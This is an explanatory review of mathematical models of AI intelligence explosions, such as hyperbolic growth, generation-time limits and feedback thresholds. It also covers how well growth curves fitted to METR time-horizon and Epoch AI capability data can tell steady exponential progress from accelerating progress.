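A^(1−r) = A₀^(1−r) + (1−r)kt

where A₀ is the starting level. If r is above 1, the left side is 1/A^(r−1) and the last term is negative, so 1/A^(r−1) falls in a straight line. It reaches zero, and A therefore reaches infinity, at the date

T = 1/((r−1)·k·A₀^(r−1))

This is the hyperbolic curve A = A₀/(1 − t/T)^(1/(r−1)), which becomes infinite at time T. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that any system that always improves at least as fast as this equation requires will also become infinite by T.

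In every row of the next table, A starts at 1 and initially grows at the same speed. The value of k makes A double every year when r is 1.

| r | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.5 | None |
| 0.5 (quadratic) | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 7.5 | None |
| 1 (exponential) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | None |
| 1.2 (hyperbolic) | 2.1 | 5.1 | 15 | 368 | 7.2 years |
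| 1.4 (hyperbolic) | 2.3 | 7.5 | 86 | Already infinite | 3.6 years |

When r is above 1, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. In the AI Futures Project's curve, each doubling takes 92% as long as the last, the same shape that an r of about 1.12 gives. But the project applied its curve to the time horizon, whereas explosion models usually describe the efficiency of software.

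### How AI researchers change the exponent

The value of r comes from the idea-production equation that Whitfill and colleagues used, but with researchers in place of computing power for experiments. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

- A is the stock of ideas. In models of AI research it usually means software efficiency, or how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do.
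- L is the number of researchers, and δ is the productivity of each.
- λ measures how well research scales with the number of researchers. If λ is 0.8, doubling the researchers makes progress only 1.74 times as fast, because some of them duplicate or get in the way of each other's work.
- β is again how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers achieve a percentage growth rate 1.41 times lower once A has doubled.

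If the number of researchers stays fixed, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth slows. In Jones's account, technology grew exponentially only because the population did too.

AI removes the need to wait for more people. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord sets out the argument. Suppose AI does all the research. The amount of research labour is then the computing power C that a company devotes to it, multiplied by the efficiency A of its software:

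L = C·A

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ·(CA)^λ·A^(1−β) = δC^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If C changes slowly enough to treat as constant, this is the standard model with k = δC^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is explosive if λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, r is 1.3. Doubling efficiency then makes research 1.74 times as productive and the remaining ideas 1.41 times as hard to find, so the growth rate rises by a factor of 1.23. If β were 1, r would be 0.8, and the extra labour would not make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

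Chan and colleagues instead use r for the ratio λ/β, and cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Both versions of r equal 1 when λ equals β, so they give the same threshold for accelerating growth. Their values can differ elsewhere. In the example with λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, the ratio is 1.6 and Ord's r is 1.3.

In this derivation, the amount of AI labour explodes because more efficient software lets a company run more copies of an AI, without making the AI more intelligent. Ord treats the model as a rough lower bound because the copies could also work on making AI more intelligent. But the model is generous in assuming that AI can do every part of the research and that research needs only labour.

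Chan and colleagues discuss several obstacles that the equation leaves out. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited available data suggest that software improvements alone can't cause explosive growth. Training data may also run short outside fields such as programming. A few tasks that resist automation could hold up all the others, although work by Davidson and colleagues suggests that fast enough automation of both hardware and software research could in principle overcome this. Finally, some steps take a long time, such as the largest training runs, which can last three months or more. Ord's revision of the model builds on this last obstacle.

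### What an infinite prediction means

A hyperbola passes every finite level before its end date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chan and colleagues likewise treat infinite progress as the point where the model breaks down.

Capability presumably has a ceiling, whether from physics, hardware or the limits of intelligence. A hyperbola could still describe growth well until it nears that ceiling, just as an exponential can describe the early part of a logistic curve. Proponents of hyperbolic models claim only that a hyperbola fits some important period of growth better than an exponential would.

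That stretch can cover a very wide range of capability. Li and colleagues work through an example with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which are Chan and colleagues' central values. (A λ above 1 means that doubling the workforce more than doubles progress, which Jones's equation normally rules out.) If A initially grows at a rate that would double it every four and a half months, the end date comes after 16.65 months. A is about 6 times its starting level halfway through that period, and about 370 times after 15 months. If A hit a ceiling at that level, the hyperbola would stop fitting less than two months before its end date, after describing most of the growth correctly.

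A hyperbola can also fit centuries of data and then fail. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues point out that the population was still finite a month before that date.

Even if the equation is right, it doesn't give a reliable date. Li and colleagues replaced its smooth growth with separate improvements that arrive at random. If each makes software 1% better, the end date in their example has a 90% chance of falling between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each makes software twice as good, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. The uncertainty also stays the same proportion of the time left as the end date approaches.

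Uncertainty about the exponent makes forecasting harder still. When Li and colleagues varied λ/β over a range that matches one published estimate, about a quarter of the cases never exploded. Among those that did, the median time to explosion was 17 months, but 15% took more than five years. The mean was infinite because cases with a ratio barely above 1 take so long. Li and colleagues stress that these results illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts.

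### Superexponential growth without an end date

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, growth is superexponential only if r is above 1, and it then always has an end date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using powers of A. His counterexample is

dA/dt = A·log A

The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit as A does, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. To see whether it also reaches infinity, let x be the natural logarithm of A. The equation becomes dx/dt = x, so x grows exponentially and A grows as a double exponential:

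A = A₀^(e^t)

Each squaring of A takes the same time. If A goes from 10 to 100 in the first eight months, it reaches 10,000 after sixteen months and 100 million after two years. A grows very fast but is finite on every date.

If A grows at any positive speed f(A), a small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), so the total time to climb from A₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range. Growth is singular if this integral is finite. The integral is finite when f(A) is A^r with any r above 1, infinite when it is A·log A, and finite again when it is A·(log A)², so a small difference in f can determine whether growth is singular.

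Ord worked out the A·log A model himself, then discovered that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had preferred it to the hyperbolic version more than twenty years ago. Both argue that if A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as the community grows, in proportion to log A, their total output is proportional to A·log A. Ord admits that the model holds only under narrow conditions, because growth would easily fall below it if ideas got harder to find or researchers got in each other's way. He thinks it would be little more than a curiosity if AI improved continuously.

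### Improvement in generations

In practice, a company has to develop, train and deploy a better model before the model can help with research. Ord compares this to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound grows louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. The steps in AI research can last months or years.

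He therefore describes progress by generations instead of by instants:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Suppose f(A) is A² and A starts at 1. A would reach infinity after one unit of time under the continuous equation dA/dt = A². If each generation instead adds A² to A, then A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. It roughly squares each time but stays finite, because a finite number of finite gains cannot add up to infinity, however fast f grows.

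An infinite result within a finite time therefore requires infinitely many generations within that time. Ord calls the length of one trip round the loop the generation time, and writes Tₙ for the nth. He proves that growth is singular if and only if it meets both of these conditions:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... have a finite sum.
- The gains in A from all the generations sum to infinity.

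If the generation times don't shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, only finitely many generations can finish before any given date, so A is still finite on that date, however large the gains are. If the sum is finite, all the generations finish by a definite date, and A passes every level before then as long as its gains sum to infinity.

A can become infinite in finite time even if each generation adds less than the one before, as long as the gains sum to infinity and the generation times have a finite sum. For an example near the boundary, suppose the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds 1/n to A. The times sum to about 101 months, but the gains form the harmonic series, which grows without limit, so A becomes infinite after about 101 months.

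Suppose instead that the nth generation takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, the first four generations take just over two months and bring it to a number with 620 digits. But the total time in months, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., grows without limit as generations are added, so A never becomes infinite.

In practice, the second case is much more explosive. In the first case, one month before A becomes infinite, it has gained only about 461 points, and gaining them takes roughly 10^200 generations. Whether growth is singular depends on its behavior in the limit, which may be of little use for forecasting the next few years.

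The theorem also implies that shrinking doubling times can show that growth is superexponential, but not that it becomes infinite in a finite time. In the earlier example, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. But if every generation of AI takes three months, only 13 generations can finish in that time, and the next would have to provide infinitely many doublings at once. Doubling times can still shrink towards zero, because each generation can bring larger gains than the last.

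Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a continuous model, in which an improvement adds to research labour only after a fixed delay. They prove that any delay, however short, prevents A from reaching infinity. With a delay of three months and λ/β at 1.386, log A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, which is double exponential growth. The proof would not apply if some improvements helped research instantly.

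### Solomonoff's example

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a loop in which the generations do get shorter. Ord gives a simplified version. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI then takes over the research that makes them faster. After the first doubling, the AI researchers also think twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next. The one after that takes half a year, and so on:

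2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

In this model, the times between improvements form a geometric series that sums to four years, while the gains add up to infinity. The model therefore meets both of Ord's conditions, and computers would be infinitely fast after four years.

The generation times can shrink more slowly than that and still add up to a finite total. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that it is enough for the nth generation to be n² times as fast as the first, since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... is finite. If it is only n times as fast, the generation times form the harmonic series, whose sum is infinite, so there is no date by which all the generations are complete.

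The original model, in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that it will halve every two years once AI has added the equivalent of as many computer scientists as there are human ones. If a year's budget can initially buy as much AI research capacity as the whole human field has, growth becomes infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because AI's own contribution soon matters much more than the budget.

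Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity either. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations stop being valid near that point, and that his own equations depended on computing costs continuing to fall exponentially. New technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, had kept costs falling until then. He still thought research capacity could grow at least a hundredfold during the 11 years.

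### When generations can't get any shorter

If no generation in the simplified example can take less than three months, the first four still take 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/4 years, and computers are 16 times as fast after 3 years and 9 months. From then on, each doubling takes three months, so speed grows sixteenfold a year. After four years, when their speed would have become infinite without this limit, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start.

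Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. The loops that could improve AI take anywhere from decades, for designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines, to seconds, for rewriting the software around a model. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Ord expects an agent that keeps rewriting the software around it to run out of improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same.

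Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, are more optimistic about shortening the slow loops. Better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient in the past, so each generation of AI could make them faster for the next. Chan and colleagues add that developers can keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but they say it is unclear how far either approach can go. Ord objects that training could become ten or a hundred times faster and still have a minimum length, and any minimum rules out singular growth.

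If each generation also improves A by the same proportion, he expects an explosion to have four phases:

1. Human researchers drive progress, and A grows exponentially.
2. AI does more and more of the research. Generation times fall, the growth rate rises, and growth is superexponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum. A grows exponentially again, but much faster than before.
4. A approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off.

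If each generation doubles A and the generation time falls from twelve months to three, growth rises from twofold to sixteenfold a year. A forecaster who fitted a hyperbola during the second phase would wrongly predict that A would become infinite on a particular date. The forecast would start to fail before that phase ended, because the growth rate rises more and more slowly as it nears its new level.

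The phases depend on how much each generation improves A. If each generation added the same amount to A instead of the same proportion, growth would become linear once generation times stopped falling. If the proportion kept rising, growth would remain superexponential in the third phase, but A would still not become infinite at any finite time. The ceiling could also be well below the highest possible intelligence, for example if silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data reached their limits first.

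### Why measurements along the way can't settle it

Ord's conditions concern infinite sums, and no finite number of terms determines whether an infinite sum is finite. Growth could therefore speed up after looking too slow for an explosion, or stop accelerating after looking explosive.

Suppose A grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A follows roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is the mildly accelerating curve described at the beginning, which never becomes infinite. Someone using the standard model, however, would conclude from the same three months that r is above 1 and that A will become infinite at a finite date.

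Jafari and colleagues propose a more direct test, which compares the percentage change in the speed of improvement with the percentage change in capability. The ratio of the two, called an elasticity, equals r in the standard model. Ord counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but not strong evidence. For A·log A, the elasticity is 1 + 1/ln A, which is about 1.14 when A is 1,000. A hyperbola with r at 1.14 has the same elasticity at that point, but its elasticity stays at 1.14 as A grows, while that of A·log A falls towards 1 without reaching it.

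No real measurement of AI capability is precise enough to detect such a difference. Ord suggests watching how the elasticity changes over time, and how quickly and how far generation times can fall. He proposes requiring companies to report their generation times, which they already know. A firm minimum generation time would rule out singular growth, though shrinking times alone would not prove it.

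### A threshold that can change

A different approach asks only whether improvements are reinforcing each other now. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one other. His version is

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a small gain in AI capability would raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives review, testing and training to reach the next system, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effect of a small improvement grows over successive development cycles if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

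This threshold is closely related to the one in the standard model. If capability is the logarithm of A, the idea-production equation has a gain of λ and a difficulty of β. When the whole benefit gets through, χ is 1 and R is λ/β, the ratio that Chan and colleagues call r. In the standard model, λ and β are usually constants, so an explosion that starts never stops. In Burtsev's model, by contrast, R can rise above 1 as AI takes over more of the research and fall below it again as progress gets harder.

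Crossing the threshold therefore doesn't imply endless growth. It may not be noticeable at first, because improvements barely reinforce each other when R is just above 1. Fast progress isn't a reliable sign that R has passed 1 either, because in the simplest version of the model, a larger budget or more human researchers would speed up progress without changing R.

However much research a company does, the effect of an improvement can't grow faster than a rate of ln R divided by the length of the development cycle. If R is 1.386 and the cycle is three months, the effect takes at least 6.4 months to double, which matches the long-run rate that Li and colleagues found for log A.

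Burtsev illustrates the model with simulations that differ only in the strength of the feedback. He sets an arbitrary level of capability for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and a higher one for superintelligence, and chooses the baseline so that AGI arrives in 24 years without feedback.

| Scenario | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 96 |
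| Smooth scaling | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Weak self-amplification | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Temporary takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5 |

Nobody has measured a, χ or σ, so the dates aren't forecasts, but they show that little changes suddenly at the threshold. Even when R never comes close to 1, feedback brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. When R peaks at 1.1, it falls back below 1 well before AGI, but the progress already made remains, and superintelligence arrives 71 years early.

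Measuring R inside one company could also miss an explosion that involves several. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own research, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published work, shared tools or departing staff. Neither could sustain the process alone, but R for the pair is 1.1.

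## Whether the data can tell the curves apart

Several researchers have compared how well rival growth curves fit the same data. Their comparisons give fairly good evidence that AI progress sped up around 2024. They don't show whether it is still speeding up, and long-range forecasts depend heavily on that.

### Testing a curve on data it has not seen

A close fit to past data is weak evidence for a curve, because extra constants let a curve follow random noise in the data. A polynomial with five constants can pass exactly through any five points and still give an absurd forecast for the sixth. A held-out test is fairer, because the researcher fits each curve to the earlier data only and then measures its error in predicting the later data.

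Few comparisons of AI growth curves hold out models to test the fit. Ge and colleagues explain in the first version of *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that they had too few models to hold any out.

To test a growth curve, a researcher has to hold out the later models. Nguyen and Fithian held out whole groups of similar tasks and predicted how AIs would do on them, and METR did much the same in March 2026. Those tests show how well a formula measures each AI's ability.

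### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI ran a test of this kind in April 2026 on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code.

In the formulas below, y is the score, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants. The last column applies to METR's measure, where y is the logarithm of the time horizon.

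| Curve | Formula | What it means for the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | Exponential growth |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Two separate exponentials |
| Piecewise linear | One line, with or without a bend | Exponential growth with at most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Growth rate rises, but ever more slowly |
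| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Growth rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Growth rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + b·exp(ct) | Double exponential growth |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at t₀ |

For the time horizon, the hyperbolic curve in this table is more extreme than the AI Futures Project's. The logarithm of the horizon grows like 1/(t₀ − t) in the table's curve but only like −ln(T − t) in the project's, so a poor result for the table's curve would not count against the project's. None of the listed curves has a ceiling, so the test cannot show whether progress is levelling off.

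Epoch AI first fitted the curves to early models only, up to January 2024 for the time horizon and June 2024 for the ECI. It used each fit to predict all the later scores, then added one more observation to the data and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each cutoff.

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

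Epoch AI tested these rankings by dropping individual models or short stretches of data and checking whether another curve then ranked first. On each of the three measures that had sped up, several other accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

A held-out test keeps later data from influencing a curve's constants, but hindsight can still influence the choice of curves. Nobody could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models in early 2024, because OpenAI released the first one that September. By the time Epoch AI chose its eight curves, it was clear that reasoning models had mattered. The result is good evidence that the split describes the period well, but weaker evidence that anyone using it at the time would have forecast well.

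Reasoning may not fully explain the split either. Over the same few months, companies also gave models more computing power for each answer and used more reinforcement learning. That training has not focused on WeirdML V2's setup, which may be why progress there did not speed up. But the index covers only about a year before reasoning models, so a change of pace could easily go undetected.

### Why a single change of pace looks like steady acceleration

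Suppose a time horizon doubles twice a year for two years and four times a year after that. A smooth quadratic, with 0.25 + t + 0.5t² doublings after t years, closely matches this growth for the first four years.

| Year | Doublings with one change of pace | Doublings with smooth acceleration | Longer horizon divided by shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.25 | 1.2 |
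| 3 | 8 | 7.75 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 12 | 12.25 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 16 | 17.75 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 20 | 24.25 | 19 |

The two horizons differ by at most 19% until year 4. The error bars on METR's estimate for a single model have usually been about a factor of two in each direction (METR, 2026), so four years of such data could not separate the two curves. By year 6, their forecasts differ by a factor of 19.

The shrinking doubling times that ryan_greenblatt calculated in 2025 are ambiguous for the same reason. A single break in the trend late in 2024 would produce a similar, seemingly gradual decline, because the figure for that year would mix the old pace with the new one.

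Combining several companies in one trend adds another complication. In a November 2026 post to the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out that the slope of the best ECI score over time roughly doubled once, in 2024, and that this reflected a change at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but they sped up by a similar factor in late 2025 and then took the lead. Even if each company changed pace only once, someone who tracks only the best model at each date could see two speedups and conclude that progress keeps accelerating.

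Even within one company, the shape of the curve is hard to determine. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew a chart of Anthropic's models from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had argued that a one-off jump was not the whole explanation, but dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated a twofold speed-up, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3, so dprkay's figure is well inside METR's range.

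### A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's tasks

METR estimates each AI's time horizon first and then fits a line to the results. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss estimated everything together with a Bayesian item response model. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, called the prior, and uses the data to revise it into a posterior. Moss's model also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, which METR's does not.

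Moss tried four curves for the growth of ability, on a scale where a straight line means an exponentially growing time horizon. All four fitted almost equally well, and their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about six points in total. But the data still include an AI's other results when one is left out, so this score hardly tests how well a curve forecasts future models.

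The forecasts differed much more. The table gives the average date at which AI reaches a 50% success rate, with the 95% interval in brackets.

| Ability trend | Constants | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
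| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

Each interval assumes that its curve is correct. Like METR, Moss treated the human times as exact, and warns that this makes the intervals too narrow.

"One month" here probably means a calendar month of about 730 hours, not a working month of 167 hours. Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months for the linear trend. At that rate, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 5 hours and 20 minutes, the horizon reaches 167 hours around September 2027 and 730 hours around June 2028. Only the June 2028 date falls inside the linear trend's interval.

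The results of November 2026 allow a rough check. If the horizon started at a 40-hour working week and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 730 hours in about February 2028. That is between the quadratic and linear dates, and close to the power law's. This is too little evidence to choose between the curves, especially as METR had changed its tasks by November 2026.

The power law could have curved either way, and the fitted version accelerated, so Moss found no support for growth slower than exponential under this model. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a finite date, but the posterior for that date hardly moved from the prior. Whether someone first expected a singularity around 2030 or 2045, the data would have barely changed their view.

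METR staff replied that data going back to GPT-2 would probably favour a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. When Moss added the older models, the scores of the four shapes moved even closer together, to within about three points. The longer record also has a visible kink that no single smooth curve follows well. Moss did not test the kind of curve that did best in Epoch AI's comparison, a line with a break around the first reasoning models.

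### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Moss calls the task length at which an AI has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty the typical horizon, and the length at which its success rate over all tasks is 80% the marginal horizon. If an AI succeeds 99%, 80% and 20% of the time on three one-hour tasks, it has an 80% chance on the typical task but averages only 66%, so it would need shorter tasks to average 80%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon came out at 21 minutes and the marginal one at less than a minute. METR's figure was about 15 minutes.

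METR staff answered that their curve already reflects the hard tasks, because they fit it to every attempt at every task of a given length. Moss agreed that METR's figure was not the typical horizon, but doubted that it was quite the marginal one. For the newest model they discussed, probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss put the typical horizon at about 110 minutes and the marginal one at 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes.

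A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model that also used the marginal definition, but its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's. The difference probably comes from tasks that nobody had timed, for which human times were estimated. Moss's model treats errors in these estimates as real differences in difficulty, which makes tasks of the same length look more varied than they are, while the statistician measured that variation only on tasks that people had completed.

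A tenfold disagreement moves the dates by only a year or two. On the linear trend, AI reaches 80% success on one-month tasks in February 2029 under the typical definition and in October 2030 under the marginal one. On the quadratic trend, the dates are February 2028 and January 2029. The choice of definition shifts the whole curve but doesn't help determine which shape is right.

### A hyperbolic fit and its correction

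In August 2025, an online analysis claimed that a hyperbola, h = C/(T − t)ⁿ, fitted METR's time horizons much better than an exponential. The horizon would become infinite in November 2025 if n is 1, May 2026 if n is 2, and November 2026 if n is 3.

The analyst's mistake was to fit the two curves by different rules. The hyperbola's constants minimised squared error in the horizon, while the exponential's minimised squared error in the horizon's logarithm. The analyst then compared the curves on squared error in the horizon, which favoured the hyperbola because only its constants had been chosen to minimise that error.

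A second analyst noticed this and refitted both curves using the same rule. The table shows the total squared error in the horizon, in the units of the original analysis, with n = 2.

| How the constants were chosen | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| Original comparison, with different rules | 1.29 | 0.21 |
| Both from errors in the horizon | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Both from errors in its logarithm | 1.29 | 6.9 |

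The exponential did better whenever both curves followed the same rule, and the first analyst accepted the correction. There was already a sign of this in the original results, where the hyperbola's error kept falling as n rose, up to 40. If T = n/k, then (1 − t/T)^(−n) approaches e^(kt) as n increases, so the hyperbolas that fitted best were the ones most like an exponential.

The three end dates have passed and METR's horizons are still finite, which rules out those three hyperbolas but not one with a later end date. The correction didn't establish that growth is exponential either. The second analyst also fitted a double exponential, which was almost indistinguishable from the exponential over the period measured, and an S-curve, which had a lower error but more constants.

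*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also finds little support so far for superexponential growth in METR's measure. It argues for comparing AI's reliability at each task length with people's, instead of using a fixed success rate. By that comparison, it forecasts that AI will match people at every length in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty.

### Few models, noisy scores and changing tasks

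METR has recorded thousands of task attempts, but each new frontier model adds only one point to the growth curve. When researchers fit a quadratic to evenly spaced, independent measurements, the error in the estimated acceleration is roughly proportional to

s/(√n · L²)

where s is the noise in each measurement, n is the number of models and L is the length of the record in years. Testing four times as many models over the same period would halve the error. Spreading the same number of models over twice as many years would cut it to a quarter. To learn whether growth is accelerating, waiting helps more than testing extra models from the same period.

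Eight attempts at one task provide much less information than single attempts at eight different tasks, because the results of repeated attempts are correlated. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI's attempts at a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts had been independent.

The newest models strongly influence any estimate of acceleration, and their scores are the least reliable. In METR's March 2026 analysis, leaving out publicly available tasks reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because of a few research problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5.

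Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success reduced the horizon to 9 hours. The horizon fell despite the better record because METR's formula gives a strong model almost no chance of failing an easy task. A few such failures therefore make the fitted success curve much flatter, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

Most of the reasonable changes METR tried shortened the newest horizons, and several had less effect on older ones. For instance, the longest human times are probably overestimates, as the highest values in noisy data tend to be. Correcting for this might cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the figure. A 35% cut would remove 0.6 of a doubling from the end of the curve, more than twice the largest gap between the two curves in the first four years of the earlier example. Noise could therefore account for some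 of the apparent acceleration.

Changes to the tests can also change the shape of the measured curve. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The November results from Kinniment and colleagues use an even newer suite. Epoch AI has also changed how it calculates the ECI to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Anyone who combines old and new scores could mistake a change of method for a change in AI progress.

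### What would separate the curves

The next table shows where four kinds of growth would lead, each starting in November 2026 from a time horizon of 40 hours that is doubling every 3.6 months.

| Growth after November 2026 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, with a ceiling of 80 hours | 79 hours | 80 hours |
| Doubling time returns to 7 months | 130 hours | 430 hours |
| Doubling time stays at 3.6 months | 400 hours | 4,100 hours |
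| Each doubling takes 8% less time than the last | 530 hours | 23,000 hours |

One year of good measurements would reveal a ceiling this low, and probably a return to the old pace. It would not distinguish steady exponential growth from shrinking doubling times, because the time horizons they predict would differ by only about a third. After two years the predictions would differ more than fivefold, with horizons of about two working years under steady growth and eleven under shrinking doubling times. Nobody can time people on enough tasks of that length, so METR's measure may stop working before the two curves are far enough apart to distinguish.

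The ECI avoids this problem because it doesn't use human times. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, above the trend that reasoning models had followed before GPT-6 Astra. One high score could be ordinary scatter or another one-off jump. Successive models scoring further and further above the old trend would be much better evidence of continuing acceleration.

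Following each company separately would also help. If Anthropic's pace stays where it has been since late 2025, that supports nostalgebraist's account of one change in pace per company. If Anthropic and OpenAI both speed up again, continuing acceleration becomes more likely. METR could also run older models on its newest tasks, which would show how much of any new bend in the curve comes from the change in tasks.

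Epoch AI could already run a better held-out test by scoring the eight curves it published in April 2026, with their fits unchanged, on models released since then. Those models' results could not have influenced the constants or the choice of curves.

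## Whether the curves describe AI or the tests used to measure it

A curve that predicts future test results well may still describe AI's capabilities poorly. The curve's shape depends partly on the scale researchers choose, and the tasks that are easiest to test may differ from the work people want done.

### The same models on two scales

Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 points a year on the scale that Epoch AI later converted into the ECI, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also compared the scores with METR's results and fitted a conversion:

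time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

Here C is a model's score. The conversion accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The trend reaches scores of 1.55, 2.10 and 2.65 a year apart, which correspond to horizons of 3, 24 and 181 minutes. So the score rises linearly while the horizon grows 7.6-fold a year. Ho and colleagues put the horizon's doubling time at around five months, but their formula gives 4.1 months, or 3.4 to 5.0 months across the interval for the yearly gain in score.

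Similarly, a chess player whose Elo rating rises linearly has exponentially growing odds of beating an opponent whose rating stays the same. Both descriptions are correct, but they don't show whether the player's skill is growing linearly or exponentially.

### Why no measure has equal intervals

Settling that would require a scale on which every unit is the same amount of skill. Thermometers have equal units, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as going from 20 to 30. Exam scores don't work this way, and a student who scores 60% isn't 50% better at mathematics than one who scores 40%. Sceptics argue that every existing measure of AI capability is closer to an exam.

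The spacing of ECI scores comes from the logistic function. On a benchmark with slope 1, raising a score from 50% to 88% counts as two units of ability, and so does raising it from 88% to 98%. Nothing in the data shows that those gains are equal. With the cumulative bell curve, another standard choice, the second gain would count for about a fifth less than the first. That wouldn't change the broad trend much, but small changes in spacing can affect whether growth appears to be accelerating.

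A bigger problem is that the tests change along with the models. Many benchmarks introduced from 2024 onwards test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Adding them gives those skills more weight in a general score, so some of the acceleration in 2024 could come from the new tests.

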